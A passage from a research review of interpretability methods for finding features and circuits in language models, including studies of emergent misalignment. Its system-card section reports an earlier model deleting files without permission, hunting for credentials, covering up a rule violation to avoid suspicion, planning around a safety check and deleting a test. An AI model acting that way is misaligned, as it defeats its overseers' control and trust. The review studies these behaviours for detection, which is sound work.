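2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose after the training, and keep the top 1,000.
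3. Steer the original model with each of these features, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Steer the misaligned models against the same features, and check whether they behave better.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This steering showed that the feature could affect the behaviour, which its change in activation had only suggested.

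OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) applied the same method to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature that fell most is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Steering with this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused only limited bad behaviour when subtracted from the original model. OpenAI needed tests in both directions to conclude that the toxic features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

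Selecting features by change in activation has two weaknesses. Fine-tuning can change many features unrelated to the behaviour, so the relevant ones may not reach the top 1,000. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

### Contrasting two answers from one model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the comparison between models with a gradient-based score. They sample the misaligned model several times on the same prompt and pair an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't. For each answer, the score of feature i at token t of the prompt is

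δ = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

Here a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d_i is the feature's direction. g is the gradient of the answer's loss, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along d_i returned to its average. The researchers average this score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's, and average the difference over all pairs.

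Suppose the activation along d_i is 5 on the prompt and 2 on average, a difference of 3. If the slope of the loss is −0.4 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, the scores are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and −0.1 × 3 = −0.3. The bad answer's score is 1.5 higher, so the feature pushes the output towards the bad answer.

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are identical and only the gradients differ. The method is therefore ordinary attribution with the gap between the two answers' losses as the output metric, which is similar to the one in GrAInS.

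Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to two behaviours and took the 100 features with the highest scores for each. The first was emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, for which they used 35 pairs of answers. The second was undesirable validation, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, for which they used 148 pairs. For comparison, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with every feature in both sets. For emergent misalignment, they used GPT-5 to grade the answers.

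For both behaviours, the attribution set contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and the average effect was larger. Many of the features that attribution found for emergent misalignment promoted words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

The same feature had the highest attribution score for both misalignment and undesirable validation. Steering with it also produced the largest increases of any feature tested, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. It activates most on long political arguments, but steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. This is the best-supported result of the study because two sets of prompts and a separate steering test all identified the same feature.

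The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradient. The attribution method used pairs of answers sorted by whether they showed the behaviour, while the activation method compared two models without using this information. Ranking features by their activation on the same sorted answers would have been a closer comparison.

The steering results show that these features can change the behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the original answers. The most direct way to check their contribution would be to set each feature to its average activation and measure the change in the loss, which is what the score estimates.

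### The Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), published with the model, applies a wider set of methods to real transcripts. The analysis covers earlier versions of the model, in which the bad behaviour was more common. It uses SAE features, emotion vectors, similar "persona" vectors for character traits, and an activation verbaliser, which is a version of the model trained to describe an activation in words. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, but trusts its descriptions more when the same idea appears at many tokens.

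Gradient attribution was among the methods, but its contribution is unclear. The card says Anthropic used gradients "in some cases" to find causally important features, but doesn't identify any result as coming from them. For the main steering experiments, the researchers chose candidates whose interpretations seemed relevant.

| Behaviour | What the methods suggested | What steering showed |
|---|---|---|
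| Destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission | Positive emotion vectors rise beforehand, and negative emotion and "rigor" vectors fall | Positive emotions increase these actions, and negative emotions and rigor reduce them |
| Searching for credentials the model shouldn't use | A feature for unsafe and risky code is active | Both adding and subtracting the feature reduce the search |
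| Covering up a rule violation | SAE features and the verbaliser both indicate concealment | Not reported |
| Deleting a test while thinking about how a grader will react | The verbaliser mentions grading, but no SAE feature for it appears | Not tested |

The result for destructive actions has the best support, because the activations in ordinary transcripts match the effects of steering. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions lead the model to act at once, while negative ones make it pause and reason before acting.

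In the credentials example, subtracting the risky-code feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means, and adding a moderate amount of it made the model refuse. A gradient at the starting point would have predicted opposite effects for adding and subtracting the feature, and one of those predictions would have been wrong.

In one of the two cover-ups, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and then widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. SAE features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbaliser described an attempt to cheat while keeping "plausible deniability". The agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that the model represented its action as deceptive. Neither method tested whether this representation caused the action.

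The methods also disagreed. When a safety check blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around it, features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by saying that the features track getting around a check, whether or not the model considers it wrong. In the deleted-test example, the verbaliser mentioned graders on about 10% of tokens. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suspects that its SAE is too small to have a feature for grading. But the task's instructions mentioned rewards, so the verbaliser might have inferred the grader from the context.

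Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the card doesn't report emotion vectors for the cover-ups or SAE features for the episodes in which the model cheated after repeated failures. This leaves two explanations open. The emotion vectors might represent states that drive behaviour, or they might represent features of the situation, such as having few options left, that people usually describe in emotional words. Peiris favours the second explanation, partly because steering with "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a character trait, had the same effect on destructive actions. Both might make the model treat its situation as risky. This is plausible, but an emotion and a trait could also affect the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

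Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the cover-up transcripts. If the vectors' activations stayed flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss this kind of misconduct. The comparison would take little work, since Anthropic already has the transcripts, the emotion vectors and the concealment features. Finding out which representation causes the concealment would still require an intervention.

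## How much does agreement between the methods prove?

Attribution and steering both picked out OpenAI's "provocative" feature, which makes it look well supported. A second method adds little support, though, if it tends to produce the same errors as the first, and neither method adds much if its result changes whenever someone repeats the analysis.

### Does one method agree with itself?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of a poll, and measure how much it varies. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and completing a date range with a later year. For their main test, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats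 allowed, and used each to extract a circuit. They also tried fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts.

In this table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits have in common divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
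|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing changed the circuits least in these averages, although *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit survives limited changes to the dataset, cites this study as evidence that paraphrasing changes EAP-IG circuits markedly. The paraphrase row leaves out subject-verb agreement, so it isn't fully comparable with the other rows.

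Redrawing the prompts changed the circuits much more than using fresh datasets did. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low overlap for redrawn prompts to sampling noise, but this can't explain the difference unless the fresh datasets were larger, because two redrawn datasets should differ from each other about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size.

To see where the variation begins, Méloux and colleagues also measured the real effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, an edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For attribution patching's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging should remove much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Edges with scores far above the cutoff would then nearly always stay in the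 circuit, while those near the cutoff would be included only some of the time. The overlap measure counts both kinds equally, and they acknowledge that it could hide a stable core of edges.

Changing the method's settings could alter a circuit almost completely. The seven versions compared in the instruction-tuned Llama model differed in how they computed gradients, combined scores over prompts and replaced activations. On the later-year task, one version kept 28 edges and another kept 10. They shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their circuit errors were almost the same (19% and 20%).

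The indirect object circuits in that comparison had 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. We would expect circuits that reproduce so little of the behaviour to be unstable, so we can't infer much from their instability about how stable a working circuit would be.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets as a minimum standard. They also recommend varying the corruption, because the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise they added to the prompts.

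### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

A circuit can be stable without revealing anything about a particular task. Li and Subramani tested for this in the circuits from their comparison of EAP-IG with RelP. A task's circuit again contains the variables that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. Reuse is the share of a prompt's top 10% that belongs to this circuit, averaged over the prompts.

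They then set whole circuits to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from zeroing its own circuit than from zeroing another task's.

| Variables and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
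| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recur from prompt to prompt. These results held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

Much of the high reuse arises because EAP-IG chose mostly MLP layers, whatever the task. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, and a list of the top 10% has room for 24 components. MLP layers filled nearly all of those places, so the circuit for any task contained most of the model's MLP layers and little else. This also weakens one of Li and Subramani's controls, which compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched for size and type. Too few MLP layers remain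 outside the Gemma circuits to build such a set.

When the analysis was repeated with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and used a tenth as many units. The feature circuits' average reuse was still only 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons.

Low reuse doesn't always mean that a method is unreliable. In the indirect object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the recurring features would therefore discard the ones that select the name.

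### Finding circuits without contrast prompts

Corrupted prompts are one source of instability, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose a method that ranks components without them. Spectral Circuit Analysis uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, rather than its activations:

1. Write 100 examples of a task in five wordings each. Compute the gradient of the task loss for every wording, and average the five gradients for each example.
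2. Take the part of these gradients that belongs to one layer's attention heads or to its MLP. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to keep the directions that account for 95% of their squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply the score by how closely the 100 gradients in that part of the layer line up.

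The method is based on the idea that directions common to many examples reflect the task, while the wording causes only smaller variations. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On most tasks in GPT-2 small, its rankings recovered behaviour about as well as those of the edge attribution patching family. In Pythia-160M, it did about as well on six tasks but was slower to find the important heads on several others.

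The rankings on the indirect object task can be checked against the 26 heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified by hand. Average precision, which is high when the known heads come near the top, was 0.694 for the new method and 0.86 to 0.89 for the edge attribution patching family. A random ranking would score about 0.18. The new method placed the Name Movers higher than EAP-IG did, but was worse at finding the Duplicate Token Heads.

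The abstract reports that all of the top ten heads belonged to the known circuit. A repeat with three random seeds gave an average of 93%. In the same test, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of wordings. If averaging over wordings isolates the task, as they propose, more wordings should raise the figure. Instead it fell from 97% with two wordings to 87% with fifteen, although that is a difference of only about one head in ten.

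The method agrees with EAP-IG on the top heads, and one of the two rankings doesn't depend on a corrupted prompt, so those heads are unlikely to be an artefact of how the corrupted prompts were worded. But both methods use gradients of the same model on the same task, so they could share other errors.

### What the methods share

Most methods in this field have more in common than these two do. They use the same activations, often with the same contrast prompts and output metric. Feature-based methods may use the same dictionary, and nearly all of them assume that concepts correspond to linear directions.

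| Methods that agree | What they share | An error that could affect both |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG and RelP | Prompt pair and metric | Missing information that is the same in both prompts |
| Attribution patching and activation patching | Prompt pair, metric and the practice of changing one variable at a time | Giving a redundant head a score near zero |
| Attribution and steering on one SAE feature | The feature's direction and label | Attributing a real effect to the wrong concept |
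| A probe and a steering vector built from the same examples | The examples | Following an accidental difference between the two sets, such as tone |

In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 features affect an answer. Each of two methods flags 80% of these features, but also 20% of the 900 that don't affect the answer. On its own, each method therefore flags 80 features that affect the answer and 180 that don't, so a feature it flags has about a 31% chance of affecting the answer.

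If the methods' errors are independent, both will flag 64 of the features that matter (80% of 80) and 36 of those that don't (20% of 180). A feature that both flag therefore has a 64% chance of mattering, about double the 31% chance for a feature flagged by the first method when the second hasn't been run.

Now suppose a flaw in the prompts makes both methods wrongly flag the same 135 features. Each method still makes 180 false flags, but only the other 45 are independent, and about three of those will match. Both methods then flag 64 features that matter and about 138 that don't. A feature flagged by both has only a 32% chance of mattering, almost the same as a feature flagged by one method.

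Disagreement is also hard to interpret. EAP-IG and RelP found very different circuits for the same task, perhaps partly because the two methods measured different things. Li and Subramani used a version of RelP that holds the attention weights constant, which leaves out all effects through queries and keys. They also used RelP to score the effect of restoring clean activations, but EAP-IG to score the effect of corrupting them.

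### An effect through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that an intervention can have the expected effect through a route the model wasn't using. Their simplest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The value of h₁ also follows x but has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0.

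Suppose x is 1, and we patch in the activation from a run with x = 5, but only along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction midway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This looks like a successful patch of the signal, although h₃ hasn't changed. The patch changes the output through h₂, even though the two runs differ along v because of h₁.

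Gradient attribution along v does not reveal that v is a badly chosen direction. The activation differs by 4/√2 along v, and the output's slope along v is 2/√2, so the score is 4, exactly the measured effect. The two methods agree because both measure what happens along v. Scoring the units separately gives 0, 0 and 4, which correctly identifies h₃.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to search layer 8's MLP activations for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the "Mary and John" task. They then patched activations between prompts with the names in opposite orders. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the direction's effect fell to 13.5%.

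Makelov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a direction from the residual stream, the gradient of the difference in the Name Movers' attention to the two names. Patching along this direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference, so on average the wrong name had the higher logit. The effect was still 106.5% after they removed the direction's causally disconnected part. A gradient can therefore supply a good direction when researchers already know which heads read the information.

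Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network supports the first objection, because a rotation of its hidden layer makes v the direction that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues concede this but point out that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of different components.

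Both sides accept that the patch works, but they disagree about when a direction counts as the model's own variable. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it, the patch alone is poor evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may be faithful to the same behaviour. Suppose heads A and B both copy "Mary" to the output, and either is enough. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one with only B. Méloux and colleagues cite an earlier paper led by Méloux, which found that several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well.

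More prompts would reduce instability by making each head's score less noisy, but they wouldn't settle whether A or B is the right circuit, because both work. If two methods both give high scores to heads with large activations, they might select A every time, and their agreement would make A look like the only answer. Méloux and colleagues say the instability of their circuits is consistent with there being several valid explanations, but doesn't prove it.

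Better tests can often resolve the ambiguity. Disabling A alone, B alone, and then both in the full model would reveal the redundancy, and the correct description would be "A or B". But this requires researchers to look for alternatives after finding a circuit that works.

### What carries over from research on inputs

Another well-known objection to attribution comes from research on inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers change when the weights are random. Plain gradients passed the test, but according to Makelov and colleagues' summary, one popular class of methods was insensitive to whether the model had been trained. Maps from those methods may mostly trace the outlines in the image, so two of them could agree closely without revealing anything about the model.

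These results cover only pixels, but researchers can run the same test on internal variables. Scrambling the weights of the layers after a variable should change its score, since the gradient depends on those layers. The scrambled model also provides a baseline for agreement. If two methods' rankings correlate at 0.6 in the trained model and 0.5 in the scrambled one, most of their agreement probably comes from something other than what the model has learned, such as the size of the activations.

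Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour, including whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each.

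An example with one variable shows why. Take a baseline of x = 0, an input of x = 1 and two possible models:

M₁ = x

M₂ = 4x − 3x²

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the slope is 1 for M₁ and −2 for M₂, so a small increase in x would raise M₁'s output and lower M₂'s, a difference the score doesn't show.

The theorems are about inputs, but this example also works if x is a neuron's activation. The score is still useful, because its value of 1 is how much either output would fall if x returned to the baseline. The theorems show what can go wrong across a broad class of possible models, but not how often it goes wrong in trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, because running the model repeatedly can then answer it better than many attribution methods. For internal variables, that means choosing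 an intervention and measuring its effect.

### Checks that make agreement informative

An intervention is a stronger test if researchers write down the expected result first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues partly did this by fixing their feature labels in advance. The prediction should also be specific. Suppose a random disturbance changes a model's answer in half of all trials, but changes it to "Sacramento" in only 1% of all trials. If the proposed mechanism always produces "Sacramento", learning only that the answer changed doubles the odds in the mechanism's favour, while learning that it changed to "Sacramento" multiplies them by 100.

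The test prompts should be different from those used to find the variables. Otherwise, researchers may select variables that scored high by chance and then measure the same chance effect again. Some of the test prompts should also have different wording, not just new names in the same template, because the methods may agree only on features of that template.

Random controls show whether an effect depends on the chosen variables at all. A suitable control is a random direction of the same length for a steering vector, or a random set with the same number and types of components for a circuit. But this test can be too easy to pass. Li and Subramani found that, on most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than removing a random set, but removing an EAP-IG circuit did hardly any more damage than removing another task's circuit. Another task's circuit, or another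 concept's steering vector, is therefore a better control for claims about a specific behaviour.

These checks don't show how often two methods make the same mistake, because researchers don't know the full correct circuit of an ordinary language model. *InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), provides small transformers trained to perform tasks through known circuits. The researchers swap activations between inputs and train each model to respond as the known algorithm would. They also train it so that components outside the circuit don't affect the output.

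Researchers could run two methods on models trained to follow one known circuit, count the errors the methods share, and replace the invented figure of 135 with a measured one. The measured figure might be too low for ordinary models, which may have more redundancy.
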